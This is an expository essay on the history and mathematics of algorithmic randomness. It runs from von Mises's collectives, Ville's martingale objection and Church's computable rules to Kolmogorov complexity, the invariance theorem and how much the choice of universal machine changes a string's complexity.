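# Equivalent definitions of algorithmic randomness and the dependence of Kolmogorov complexity on the universal machine

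## What a definition of randomness has to do, and the terms it needs

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematical logic that studies when a single string or sequence of symbols counts as random, whatever process produced it. The theory of infinite sequences goes back to a definition Richard von Mises proposed in 1919, and Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin began the theory of finite strings in the 1960s. Between 1966 and 1975, mathematicians proved that defining random infinite sequences by statistical tests, by betting or by incompressibility gives the same set of sequences. The incompressibility definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, which depends on the machine that runs the program. This dependence doesn't affect which infinite sequences count as random, but it does affect how complex a particular finite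 object is, as well as later definitions of intelligence, optimisation and goals based on description length.

### Two strings of twenty bits

Toss a fair coin twenty times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Here are two of the possible results:

- 00000000000000000000
- 10010011011000111011

The second is the start of a longer string in Vitányi's *Randomness*, which he obtained by flipping a quarter. Every string of twenty bits, including these two, has probability 2^-20, a little less than one in a million. Yet most people who saw the first would suspect that the coin was unfair. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives the similar case of a lottery whose winning numbers are all even for a whole year. Almost everyone concludes that something is wrong, and classical probability theory does not explain why.

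Pierre-Simon Laplace answered in the early nineteenth century that people sort the possible outcomes into classes and find an outcome extraordinary when its class is very small. Twenty tosses fit this account. Only two of the 1,048,576 possible strings have all their bits alike, whereas 772,616, about 74 percent, contain between eight and twelve ones. The coin-flip string above has eleven ones, so it belongs to the larger class.

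Probability theory does not fix the classes. The coin-flip string also belongs to the class of strings identical to 10010011011000111011, which has one member. Nor can we tell which classes are natural by looking at a string. Vitányi gives the example 01000110110000010100111001, which looks about as disorderly as a series of coin flips but comes from writing down all strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) identifies part of the problem as making precise what anyone means by a "pattern". A sceptic can name a suspicious class before the tosses and bet against it, and statisticians do something similar when they fix a test in advance. But after the tosses, probability theory gives no grounds for objecting to one string over another.

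The word "random" can describe either a process or its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls a process random if chance governs it, so a thousand tosses of a fair coin are random in this sense even if they all come up heads. Product randomness is a property of the outcomes themselves. Scientists need this second notion because they often have the data before they have any theory of the process, and must decide whether to look for a deterministic law or settle for a statistical one. Their unaided judgement is a poor guide, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people see patterns in random data and miss patterns that are there.

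### Measure, and the sets that have none

From here on, a string is a finite row of bits and a sequence is an infinite one. Most of the theory begins with sequences because there is no sharp boundary between random and nonrandom strings. Eleven single-bit changes turn twenty zeros into the coin-flip string, and any choice of the change that makes it random would be arbitrary. A definition for sequences can ignore any finite number of changes and still separate random from nonrandom exactly.

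The fair-coin measure of a set of sequences is the probability that independent tosses of a fair coin produce a member of the set. The set of sequences with specified values at n given positions has measure 2^-n. For example, the sequences that start with 000 have measure 1/8, and the other sequences have the remaining 7/8. If each sequence is read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, the sequences that start with 000 fill the interval from 0 to 1/8, and their measure is the length of that interval.

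A set of sequences has measure zero if it has covers of arbitrarily small total measure. A cover is a list of strings such that every sequence in the set begins with one of them. For example, the string of n zeros covers the set whose only member is the sequence of zeros. This string has measure 2^-n, which can be made as small as one likes by increasing n. Infinite sets can also have measure zero. One example is the set of all sequences in which every second bit is 0. Only 1,024 strings of length twenty have zeros in all ten of the required places. Together these strings cover the set and have total measure 2^-10, about one in a thousand, and longer strings reduce the total further.

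Sets of measure zero matter because the laws of probability theory are statements about them. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that the sequences in which the proportion of ones tends to 1/2 have measure one, so the sequences that break this law have measure zero. A random sequence should obey the law, but 010101... also obeys it, and nobody would call that sequence random. Borel's stronger law, that all blocks of the same length occur equally often, excludes 010101... but does not exclude the sequence that David Champernowne described in 1933, which consists of the binary numerals 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another. Its blocks have the right frequencies, although a simple rule gives every bit.

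A definition of randomness cannot require a sequence to obey every law that almost every sequence obeys, which would mean belonging to no set of measure zero. No sequence meets this requirement, because every sequence x belongs to the set whose only member is x, and that set has measure zero by the same argument as for the sequence of zeros. The law that x breaks is "differs from x", which almost every sequence obeys.

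Terwijn (2015), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, concludes from this failure that no absolute notion of randomness exists and that a definition has to specify the sets with respect to which a sequence is random. This is milder than the view of the Dutch topologist Hans Freudenthal, which the failure might seem to support, that every attempt to define disorder formally must end in contradiction. A definition can avoid the problem by using only countably many sets of measure zero, meaning sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any positive number ε, however small, we can cover the first set with a set of measure at most ε/2, the second with one of measure at most ε/4, the third with one of measure at most ε/8, and so on. All the covers together have measure at most ε, so the original sets together still have measure zero. The sequences that avoid every one of these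 sets therefore have measure one, which means that such sequences exist.

In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) observed that any present or future statistical test comes with an explicit prescription for rejecting the hypothesis of randomness. He therefore admitted only the sets of measure zero for which an algorithm lists suitable covers. This family is countable because algorithms are finite texts in a finite alphabet. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this as a change from passing all tests to passing all computable tests.

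The restriction also answers the objection that no sequence could satisfy the earlier definition. An algorithm can print 0, 00, 000 and so on, which excludes the sequence of zeros. But if no program generates a sequence x, then no program can print the obvious covers of the set containing only x, because printing ever longer beginnings of x would generate x. Some sequences that no program generates are still excluded. For example, if every second bit is 0 and the other bits follow no rule, the algorithm that lists the covers described above excludes the sequence.

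### What an algorithm can compute, list or approach

A function is computable if some algorithm gives its value for every input after finitely many steps. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) uses the example of the nth prime number, which an algorithm can find by testing 2, 3, 4 and so on for divisors until it has found n primes. In the 1930s logicians defined algorithms precisely in several ways, including Alan Turing's abstract machines, and all the definitions gave the same computable functions. The theory can therefore refer to algorithms without choosing a programming language.

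A set is computably listed (the usual term is "computably enumerable") if an algorithm prints all its members and nothing else, in any order and perhaps without end. The standard example is the set of programs that eventually halt. An algorithm can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on (Franklin and Porter 2019, *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness*). Every program that halts does so in some round, and the algorithm then prints it. Running each program to completion before starting the next would fail, because a program that never halts would block the rest. Turing proved that no algorithm decides, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that the programs that run forever cannot be computably listed. If they could, an algorithm could decide whether any program halts by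 running both lists side by side and waiting for the program to appear on one of them.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approximate it from below, though the algorithm need not indicate how close it is. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines this by a computable sequence of approximations that never decreases and has the quantity as its limit. The halting programs again provide an example, similar to one in *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025). If we number all programs from 1, we can define c as the sum of 2^-n over every program n that halts. To approximate c, an algorithm starts with the estimate 0, runs the programs in rounds, and adds 2^-n when program n halts. If program 4 halts first, the estimate rises to 1/16, and if program 2 halts next, it rises to 5/16. If program 1 is still running after a trillion steps,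 it may yet halt and raise the estimate by 1/2.

No algorithm can compute c to every desired accuracy, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n stops, one would wait until the running total was within less than 2^-n of c. If program n had not stopped by then, it never would, because its stopping would push the total above c. A quantity that algorithms can approach from both below and above is computable, because the gap between the two estimates bounds the error and shrinks to zero.

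The total measure of a cover is an example of a lower semicomputable quantity. As an algorithm prints the strings of the cover, the measure of what it has printed can only grow, and there may be no way to compute the limit. Kolmogorov complexity is instead approximated from above, since finding a shorter program for a string can only lower the estimate.

### Universal machines

In this theory a machine is an algorithm that takes a string, its program, and either prints a string or runs forever. A universal machine can run every program of every other machine if the program is preceded by a translation prefix, which is fixed for each machine. Franklin and Porter construct a universal machine U by listing all machines as M0, M1, M2 and so on. U counts the ones at the start of its input until it reaches a 0, then runs the machine with that number on the rest of the input. Given 11100110, for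 instance, U counts three ones, drops the 0 and runs M3 on 0110.

U can therefore print any string that M3 prints, using a program four bits longer. The four extra bits are enough however long the string is. This is the idea behind the invariance theorem, by which the complexities measured on two universal machines differ by at most a constant.

The constant depends on the order in which the machines are listed. In the construction just given, M200 has a prefix of 201 bits. Reordering the list so that this machine comes first shortens its prefix to one bit. Both constructions yield universal machines. The 200-bit difference is slight for a string of a million bits, but it is ten times the length of the strings at the start of this section.

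### Carnap's criteria

Nobody can prove that an exact definition captures a vague idea, because proofs require exact concepts. In his 1950 book on probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described an alternative he called explication, which is the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists his four requirements. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact in its rules of use, fruitful (meaning that it figures in many general laws or theorems), and simple, though simplicity ranks below the other three.

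An explication can differ considerably from the everyday concept and still meet the similarity requirement. In Carnap's own example, which Brun (2015) retells in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with one that excludes whales, because more generalizations are true of the narrower class. All four requirements are matters of degree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses, no explication is the single correct one, and different explications of the same concept may coexist for different purposes.

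Martin-Löf's definition does well by Carnap's standard of similarity. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) credits it with uniting the ordinary ideas of even frequencies, independence, incompressibility and typicality in one exact concept. But Carnap's method gives no reason to expect that people who start from different parts of a vague idea will arrive at equivalent definitions. Martin-Löf started from the idea that a random sequence is statistically typical. The betting definition starts from the idea that a gambler cannot predict the sequence, and the complexity definition from the idea that it has no short description. Why are these definitions equivalent, and does their equivalence show that they capture what people meant by "random"?

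The other question is what changes with the choice of universal machine, and by how much. Martin-Löf noted that his definition of a random sequence does not depend on which universal test one chooses. He was more guarded about the complexity of a single string, writing only that a universal algorithm lets one "almost get rid of" the dependence. Until we know how much dependence remains, it is unclear in what sense twenty zeros are simpler than the coin-flip string, since some universal machine prints the coin-flip string from a one-bit program.

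## 1919 to 1940: von Mises's collectives and Ville's objection

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises thought that probability theory should study random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes. In 1919 he named these sequences collectives (*Kollektive* in German) and gave two axioms for them. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, by Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, states the axioms for sequences of bits. The limit axiom requires the proportion of ones among the first n bits to tend to some number p as n grows. The randomness axiom requires the proportion of ones to tend to the same p in every infinite subsequence that an admissible selection rule picks out.

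A selection rule uses only n and the earlier bits to determine whether to pick the nth bit. "Pick the bits in prime positions" is a selection rule, and so is "pick every bit that follows a one", but "pick the ones" is not. The sequence 010101... satisfies the limit axiom with p = 1/2 but fails the randomness axiom because the bits in even positions are all ones. Von Mises based the randomness axiom on the experience of casino gamblers, who had tried many systems for choosing when to bet and found none that worked in the long run.

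The randomness axiom also yields the multiplication rule for probabilities. In a collective where ones have limiting frequency p, selecting every bit that follows a one must give a subsequence in which the proportion of ones is again p. Ones fill a proportion p of all positions, and a proportion p of those are followed by another one, so the pair 11 has frequency p². In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises said that every theory of probability needs an axiom from which this result follows. He used the same method to show that a player who wins single games with frequency p wins a best-of-three set with frequency p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.648 when p is 0.6.

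In this theory, an event's probability is the limit p, so only an event that belongs to a collective has a probability. Von Mises refused to apply the theory to questions such as how probable it is that Napoleon existed.

### Why some selection rules must go

Von Mises did not say exactly which rules were admissible. If every function of n and the earlier bits is admissible, no collective exists with p strictly between 0 and 1. For any candidate sequence x, let S be the set of positions at which x has a one. If x begins 1001001101, then S begins 1, 4, 7, 8, 10. The rule "pick the nth bit if n is in S" depends only on n, so it is admissible. Applied to x, it picks only ones, which changes the limiting frequency of ones from p to 1.

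The German mathematician Erich Kamke published this argument in 1933. Nobody could write down the rule without knowing x, but the set S exists as a mathematical object just as the set of primes does. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, reports a defence by the logician Michiel van Lambalgen. On his reading, von Mises did not think of a collective as a finished object, so the set of its ones cannot be used to make a rule. Zaffora Blando replies that this still leaves von Mises without a proof that any collectives exist.

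Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested admitting far fewer rules. In effect, their rules pick a bit when the bits just before it match a fixed pattern, such as 001. Collectives for these rules exist, and Champernowne's sequence of binary numerals is one. Von Mises rejected the idea because he did not accept that a sequence anyone can predict, such as Champernowne's, could be random.

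### Wald's countable sets of rules

Popper presented his version to Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna on 6 February 1935. Abraham Wald, another member of the seminar, responded with a proposal that satisfied von Mises. Wald fixed a countable set of selection rules in advance. He argued that this was enough, since any logical system has only countably many formulas for stating rules.

Collectives for such a set exist because applying a selection rule to independent tosses of a fair coin gives independent tosses of a fair coin. By Borel's law, the sequences that fail the randomness axiom for a single rule have measure zero. The sequences that fail it for at least one of countably many rules also have measure zero, and every other sequence is a collective with p = 1/2.

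Wald also showed how to build a collective one bit at a time. Suppose there are two rules, A, which picks the even positions, and B, which picks every bit that follows a one. Before choosing each bit, we can work out which of the rules will pick it. We then sort the positions into groups according to the answer and write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on within each group. The first twelve bits are 001001001110:

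| Rules that pick the position | Positions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 3, 5, 9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| A only | 2, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B only | 7, 11 | 0, 1 |
| A and B | 4, 10, 12 | 0, 1, 0 |

The bits that A picks come from two groups. In each group the zeros are never more than one ahead of the ones, so among all of A's bits the zeros are never more than two ahead. As the number of bits grows, a lead of two becomes negligible and the proportion of ones tends to 1/2. The same reasoning applies to n rules, which give up to 2^n groups.

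With infinitely many rules, each position might have a combination of rules that never occurs again, and every group would then consist of a single 0. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2006), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, point out that adding the rules one at a time, with long waits in between, is not enough, because a rule may pick bits only rarely and each time in a new combination. They number the rules and, when sorting a position into a group, ignore all rules above a cutoff i. The cutoff for a position goes above i only when every rule up to number i that picks the position has already picked more than 3^i positions with cutoff i. Since i rules form at most 2^i groups, the excess of zeros over ones grows roughly like 2^i while the number of bits grows at least like 3^i, so the proportion of ones still tends to 1/2.

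### Church's computable rules

Wald's theorem works for any countable set of rules but does not single one out. Wald had suggested the rules that can be defined in some fixed logical system. Alonzo Church objected in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940) that the choice of system is arbitrary. Church, one of the logicians who had recently given exact definitions of an algorithm, proposed admitting exactly the computable rules. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a betting system that mathematicians know to exist but that nobody can calculate.

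There are only countably many computable rules, so Church's collectives exist, and those with p = 1/2 have measure one. None of them is computable, because if an algorithm generates a sequence, a computable rule can work out each bit before reading it and select only the 1s. Church's definition therefore excludes Champernowne's sequence, as von Mises wanted.

Under Church's definition, no algorithm can produce a collective. Wald's construction does not provide such an algorithm, because it needs a list of the rules, and no algorithm lists exactly those rules that always give an answer. Church accepted this limitation because any stricter definition would have it too. He also suggested studying a weaker definition that admits only the primitive recursive rules, a smaller class that an algorithm can list.

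### Ville's theorem

Jean Ville, a French doctoral student, was at the Vienna seminar when Popper and Wald spoke. He asked whether some laws of probability might fail for a collective whatever rules one chose. He announced his answer in 1936 and published the proof in his thesis of 1939. For every countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence with these properties:

- The proportion of ones tends to 1/2, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that one of the rules picks out.
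- However far one reads, the ones never outnumber the zeros.

In the table's twelve bits, every group starts with a 0, so each 1 has an earlier 0 in its own group to match it, and no initial segment contains more ones than zeros. Wald's method therefore already produces the sequences that Ville needed. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* notes that Wald did not discuss this property and Ville did not mention the similarity.

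In about 18 percent of sequences of twenty fair coin tosses, the ones never outnumber the zeros at any point. For a million tosses the share is about one in 1,250, and it tends to zero as the number of tosses grows. The set of infinite sequences in which the ones never lead therefore has measure zero.

The law of the iterated logarithm describes more precisely how far the number of ones should stray from n/2. With probability one, the number of ones among the first n tosses rises above n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often, and falls below it by as much infinitely often. For a million tosses this quantity is about 1,146. Ville's sequence violates the law because its number of ones never rises above n/2. In his 1955 account, translated as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), Ville recalled that he had looked for sequences whose frequency converges too rapidly.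 Lieb and colleagues show that, for any positive ε, the shortfall of ones can be kept below a constant times n^ε, whereas chance fluctuations are of the order of √n.

Adding selection rules does not remove the problem. One could add a rule that rejects a particular one-sided sequence, but the enlarged set of rules is still countable, so by Ville's theorem another one-sided sequence passes all of them.

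### Martingales

Ville proposed replacing selection rules with betting strategies that can vary the stake. A result of Laplace's had suggested to him how powerful such strategies could be. Suppose a coin lands on one side with probability 0.55, but the gambler does not know which side. The probability of two heads is then 0.2525, slightly more than a quarter. A gambler who bets $1 on heads, and then bets $2 on heads if the first toss was heads, gains one cent on average.

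In Ville's game the gambler starts with some capital, bets on each bit in order, and may stake any part of the current capital at even odds, but may not borrow. Write d(x) for the capital after the string x. Since the amount won if the next bit is 1 equals the amount lost if it is 0, or the other way round, every strategy satisfies the fairness equation

d(x) = (d(x0) + d(x1)) / 2.

Ville called a function with this property a martingale, a word gamblers had long used for betting systems. The martingales used here are never negative, because the gambler cannot stake more than the current capital.

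For example, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and always stakes half of the current capital on the next bit being 1. A one multiplies the capital by 3/2 and a zero halves it. If the first three bits are 110, the capital goes from 1 to 3/2, then to 9/4, then to 9/8. After three bits the gambler has 27/8 if all are ones, 9/8 if two are, 3/8 if one is and 1/8 if none is. Of the eight possible strings, these cases cover one, three, three and one respectively, so the eight final amounts add up to 8 and average 1, the starting capital.

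Ville's inequality follows from this constant average. It states that if a gambler starts with 1 and bets on a fair coin, the probability of ever reaching a capital of k is at most 1/k. To prove it, let the gambler stop betting as soon as the capital is at least k. Stopping is an allowed strategy, so the average capital over all strings of N bits is still 1. Let P be the proportion of these strings on which the gambler has stopped. The gambler holds at least k on those strings and at least 0 on the others, so the average is at least kP. Since this average is 1, P is at most 1/k. This holds for every N, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching k. In the example above, the gambler reaches 2 within three tosses only if the first two bits are ones, which has probability 1/4, below the bound of 1/2.

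If a martingale starts at 1 and grows without bound on every sequence in a set, it reaches every k on those sequences. The set then has measure at most 1/k for every k, so its measure is zero. Ville also proved the converse, that for every set of measure zero some martingale grows without bound on all its members. A gambler who knows that the string of the first N bits is among a fraction ε of the possible strings can multiply the starting capital by 1/ε. If every second bit is 0, the gambler can stake everything on those bits and double the capital ten times in twenty tosses, from 1 to 1,024. For any set of measure zero, the gambler can make the capital grow without bound by dividing it among bets on smaller and smaller covers of the set.

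*Algorithmic information theory and martingales* describes a strategy against sequences in which the ones never lead. If the lead of the zeros tends to infinity, the gambler can stake 1 on 0 every time, and the capital will always be 1 more than the lead. Otherwise, there is a smallest lead to which the sequence keeps returning, and after a certain point the lead never falls below it. Whenever the lead is at this value after that point, the next bit must be 0, so the gambler can stake everything. The gambler doesn't know the smallest lead or the point from which it holds, but there are only countably many possibilities, so the gambler can divide the capital into countably many parts and use one for each guess. The part behind the correct guess will grow without bound.

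Selection rules miss this because each one corresponds to a gambler who always stakes the same amount, may run up any debt, and beats the sequence only if the average gain per bet fails to tend to zero. A gambler whose winnings grow forever, but more slowly than the number of bets, does not count as having won.

Ville's definition still needs a restriction, since for any single sequence there is a martingale that bets correctly on every bit. Ville allowed only a countable set of martingales, without saying precisely which. Claus-Peter Schnorr made them algorithmic around 1970, and later authors also let the gambler choose the order in which to bet on the bits.

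### Von Mises's reply

Maurice Fréchet, Ville's supervisor, presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in October 1937, as part of a general attack on collectives. Wald protested that critics who had said the axioms excluded too many sequences were now saying that they excluded too few. Wald then offered a stronger definition, which added rules that pick infinitely many bits only from sequences in a set of measure zero. A strong collective is one from which these added rules pick only finitely many bits. Fréchet admired the idea but thought it spoiled the simplicity of von Mises's picture, and nobody seems to have taken it further. Bienvenu and colleagues observe that, with computable rules, Wald's definition would have given exactly the sequences that Martin-Löf later called random.

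Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his axioms, and he admitted that he did not understand Ville's alternative. He held that the theory had to describe repeated events such as games of chance, and that any particular problem needed only a limited set of selection rules. When critics objected that real sequences are finite, he answered that geometry uses infinite lines even though real lines are finite.

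Von Mises also argued in 1940 that appeals to measure zero assume the probabilities they should explain. If we roll a fair die repeatedly and write 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, the limiting frequency of 1s should be 1/6. But under the fair-coin measure, almost every sequence has a limiting frequency of 1/2, so we must know the probability of a six before we can choose the right measure. This is a fair objection to defining probability by measure, but it does not answer Ville. The odds in his example come from the collective's own limiting frequency, 1/2, and a gambler betting at those odds becomes infinitely rich.

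In *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter on the dispute, van Lambalgen defends von Mises on different grounds. He argues that the critics relied on views about the foundations of probability that von Mises did not share, and that the law of the iterated logarithm, as a statement about infinite sequences, has no interpretation in terms of frequencies. Zaffora Blando agrees that von Mises needed only enough disorder to derive the ordinary rules of probability, and that Ville's theorem does not undermine this project. But von Mises justified the randomness axiom by the failure of gambling systems, and a strategy that varies its stakes is also a gambling system. Ville's objection therefore succeeds against collectives as a definition of unpredictable sequences, even if they remain an adequate basis for a theory of frequencies.

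### Why collectives fell out of use

Most mathematicians were less interested in this distinction than in a convenient theory. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov had published axioms that treat probability as a measure from the start, rather than constructing it from a sequence. He did not regard von Mises's approach as a mistake, and wrote in his own book that such systems had a different aim, to connect the mathematics as closely as possible with the empirical origin of probability. The two men had exchanged five letters in 1932, after Kolmogorov reviewed von Mises's textbook, according to *Dispute and agreement between two pioneers of modern probability and mathematical statistics* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2023).

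In a review of von Mises's book, the American probabilist Joseph Doob (1937) conceded that its axioms would never lead to a contradiction but denied that consistency alone could justify a mathematical theory. By the 1950s, almost all research in probability used Kolmogorov's axioms, and collectives were mainly a subject for philosophers.

Ville's proposal to replace selection rules with martingales was forgotten even more completely. Church's 1940 paper did not mention it, and only two of the half-dozen reviews of Ville's thesis and book explained it. The probabilist Paul Lévy admitted in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale. Ville was called up in 1939, spent a year in a German prison camp and afterwards worked mostly on other subjects. Doob took up martingales, and they became a central tool of probability theory, but he used them within measure theory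 and not to define random sequences.

Kolmogorov returned to the question in 1963. He credited von Mises with showing that any application of probability must rest on frequencies, but he still thought infinite limits were useless here because real experiments are finite. He proposed testing long finite strings with only simple selection rules, since there cannot be very many simple algorithms. To make this precise, he needed a way to measure the complexity of an algorithm.

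## 1960 to 1965: complexity as shortest description

Ray Solomonoff, an American trained in physics, proposed measuring complexity by program length in a technical report of November 1960. He wanted to predict how a series of observations would continue, and complexity was only a step towards that. Kolmogorov reached the same idea in 1963 or 1964 while working on information and randomness. Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York, wrote his first paper on it in 1965, asking what it means for data to have no pattern. All three measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

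### What each of them wanted

As a young man, Solomonoff wondered whether there was a general method for discovering all scientific truths, as he recalled in a passage reproduced in *Biography and Pictures*. He studied at the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught probability. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) describe his 1956 conversation with the computer scientist John McCarthy about predicting a sequence from its beginning. McCarthy asked whether one could find a machine that prints the beginning and see what it prints next. But many machines print the same beginning and then continue differently, and they took the idea no further.

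Solomonoff's 1960 report provided a way to choose. It used Bayes's rule, which revises a starting probability, called a prior, in light of data. Solomonoff assigned the prior probability 2^-n to a string whose shortest binary description has n digits, where a description is a program for a general-purpose computer. He published a longer version as *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which presented four models of prediction but, as he admitted in the abstract, few rigorous results. He also warned readers that his main equation might be meaningless, and told them to modify it if so. Kolmogorov told his student Leonid Levin to read the paper, but Levin soon gave up.

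Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object. Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 measures the average information in messages from a source with known probabilities, which suits a telegraph office sending many congratulatory messages. In a paper of 1965, translated as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), Kolmogorov asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. To answer in Shannon's terms, one would need a probability for every possible novel. Counting possibilities is no better. Picking out one species from all that have ever lived takes fewer than 100 bits, which Kolmogorov thought ridiculously low for the hereditary information in a cockroach.

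Kolmogorov proposed to measure the information in x about y by how much shorter the shortest program for y becomes when x is given as input. In his example, y is a table of n random decimal digits, and x is the same table with each digit replaced by the last digit of its square. The table y contains about 3.32n bits. Since 3 and 7 both become 9, x does not determine y, but it still gives about 2.52n bits of information about y.

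In an essay he wrote on entering high school in 1962, Chaitin had mentioned randomness as the absence of a short description. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), he imagined a scientist who records every second whether a system emits a ray of light, producing thousands of bits that begin 0110101110. A "theory" that only lists the bits explains nothing, whereas a program much shorter than the record reveals a pattern. Chaitin therefore called a string patternless if its shortest program is about as long as the longest needed for any string of its length. At first he measured programs by the number of states in a Turing machine. The second part of his article, submitted in November 1965 and published in 1969, contained the same general definition as Kolmogorov's.

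Kolmogorov was the first to publish both a rigorous definition and a proof that the choice of machine changes the complexity by at most a constant. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Solomonoff's 1964 paper already contained a clear proof of this, though it was hard to find among the heuristic remarks. In *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968), Kolmogorov wrote that he had reached his conclusions before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and he shared the credit.

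### Plain complexity and the invariance theorem

For a machine T and a string x, let C_T(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes T print x, or infinity if no program does. The plain complexity C(x) is C_U(x) for a fixed universal machine U. Any string can be a program, unlike in prefix complexity, a later variant in which no program is the beginning of another.

One machine copies its input, so U can print any string of n bits from a program of n bits plus the translation prefix for that machine. Another reads a number in binary and prints that many zeros. A million takes 20 binary digits, so U can print a million zeros from 20 bits plus that machine's prefix.

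Levin had looked for something similar as a schoolboy in Kiev in 1963. He considered the shortest formula of arithmetic that is provable for a single number, but could not make its length independent of the way one formalises arithmetic. After he moved to a Moscow boarding school, a teacher there passed the problem to Kolmogorov, who replied that a forthcoming paper would answer it. The answer was the invariance theorem. For every machine T there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

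C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + c.

To prove this, let r be the translation prefix that makes U imitate T, and let p be the shortest program for x on T. Given r followed by p, U prints x. So C_U(x) is at most the length of p plus the length of r, and r depends on T but not on x. If T has no program for x, the right side is infinite and there is nothing to prove.

Let V be a second universal machine. The same argument works in both directions, so C_U(x) and C_V(x) differ by at most the length of the longer of the two prefixes. This length is the machine constant for U and V, and it is the same for every string. If it is 1,000 bits, the two complexities of a million-bit string differ by at most 0.1% of the string's length. As strings get longer, the difference per bit tends to zero.

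The theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the choice between two fixed machines matters less and less as strings get longer, but if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities can be any size.

The coin-flip string 10010011011000111011 from the start of this history provides an example. Starting from any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that follows these rules:

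- Given the program 1, V prints the coin-flip string.
- Given 100 zeros followed by a string q, V runs U on q.
- Given anything else, V runs forever.

V is universal because it can imitate any machine that U can, using a prefix 100 bits longer. On V the coin-flip string has complexity 1, while the string of twenty zeros has complexity at least 100. We can make this gap as large as we like by replacing 100 with a larger number.

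### Kolmogorov on the size of the constant

Chaitin conceded that his definition seemed rather arbitrary because it required specifying a computer. But he argued that the two quite different kinds of Turing machine he had studied both gave precise definitions of patternless strings, and that these strings could be proved to satisfy forms of the law of large numbers, among other properties.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant "without explicit arbitrariness", but he supposed that different reasonable choices would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be almost uniquely defined. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts would continue, and their success gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for a reader who already knows the language and style.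 At one bit per character, a novel of three million characters has a complexity of three million bits, so an uncertainty of 300 bits is one part in ten thousand.

Kolmogorov gave no argument for the figure of hundreds of bits, and his claim depends largely on the word "reasonable" excluding machines like V. Even if he was right, the figure doesn't help with short strings. He said that it is meaningless to ask how much information 0110 contains about 1100. The same applies to twenty zeros and the coin-flip string. Later writers tried to single out one machine.

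### Why most strings have no short description

A counting argument shows that most strings are nearly incompressible, whichever machine we use. To shorten a string of n bits by more than k bits, we need a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of length n have a program this short, which is a share of less than 2^-k.

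For n = 100 and k = 10, there are 2^90 − 1 programs of at most 89 bits. They can print fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of length 100, so more than 99.9 percent of those strings have complexity at least 90. For k = 0, the same argument implies that every length has at least one string that no shorter program can print.

The machine constant does not appear in these bounds. On any machine, including V, fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, although which strings these are depends on the machine.

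Kolmogorov used the same reasoning to define randomness within any large set that has a short description. For example, there are about 5.4 × 10^20 strings of 100 bits with exactly 20 ones, so we can list them and give each a 69-bit index. A machine given 100, 20 and the index can reconstruct the string. Every string in this set is therefore compressible to 69 bits plus a constant, but most cannot be compressed much further. Kolmogorov treated these as the random members of the set. They correspond to von Mises's collectives for an unfair coin, with the advantage that they are finite.

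### Why no algorithm computes complexity

Suppose an algorithm could compute C(x) for every x. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first string of complexity above N. Such a string exists by the counting argument. The program consists of the number N in binary and a fixed set of instructions for the search, including whatever prefix U needs.

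Let the fixed part be 5,000 bits long and take N = 10,000, which has 14 binary digits. The whole program then has 5,014 bits, but it prints a string chosen because its shortest program has more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. A longer fixed part leads to the same contradiction if we choose a large enough N, because the number of binary digits in N grows much more slowly than N. So no algorithm computes C.

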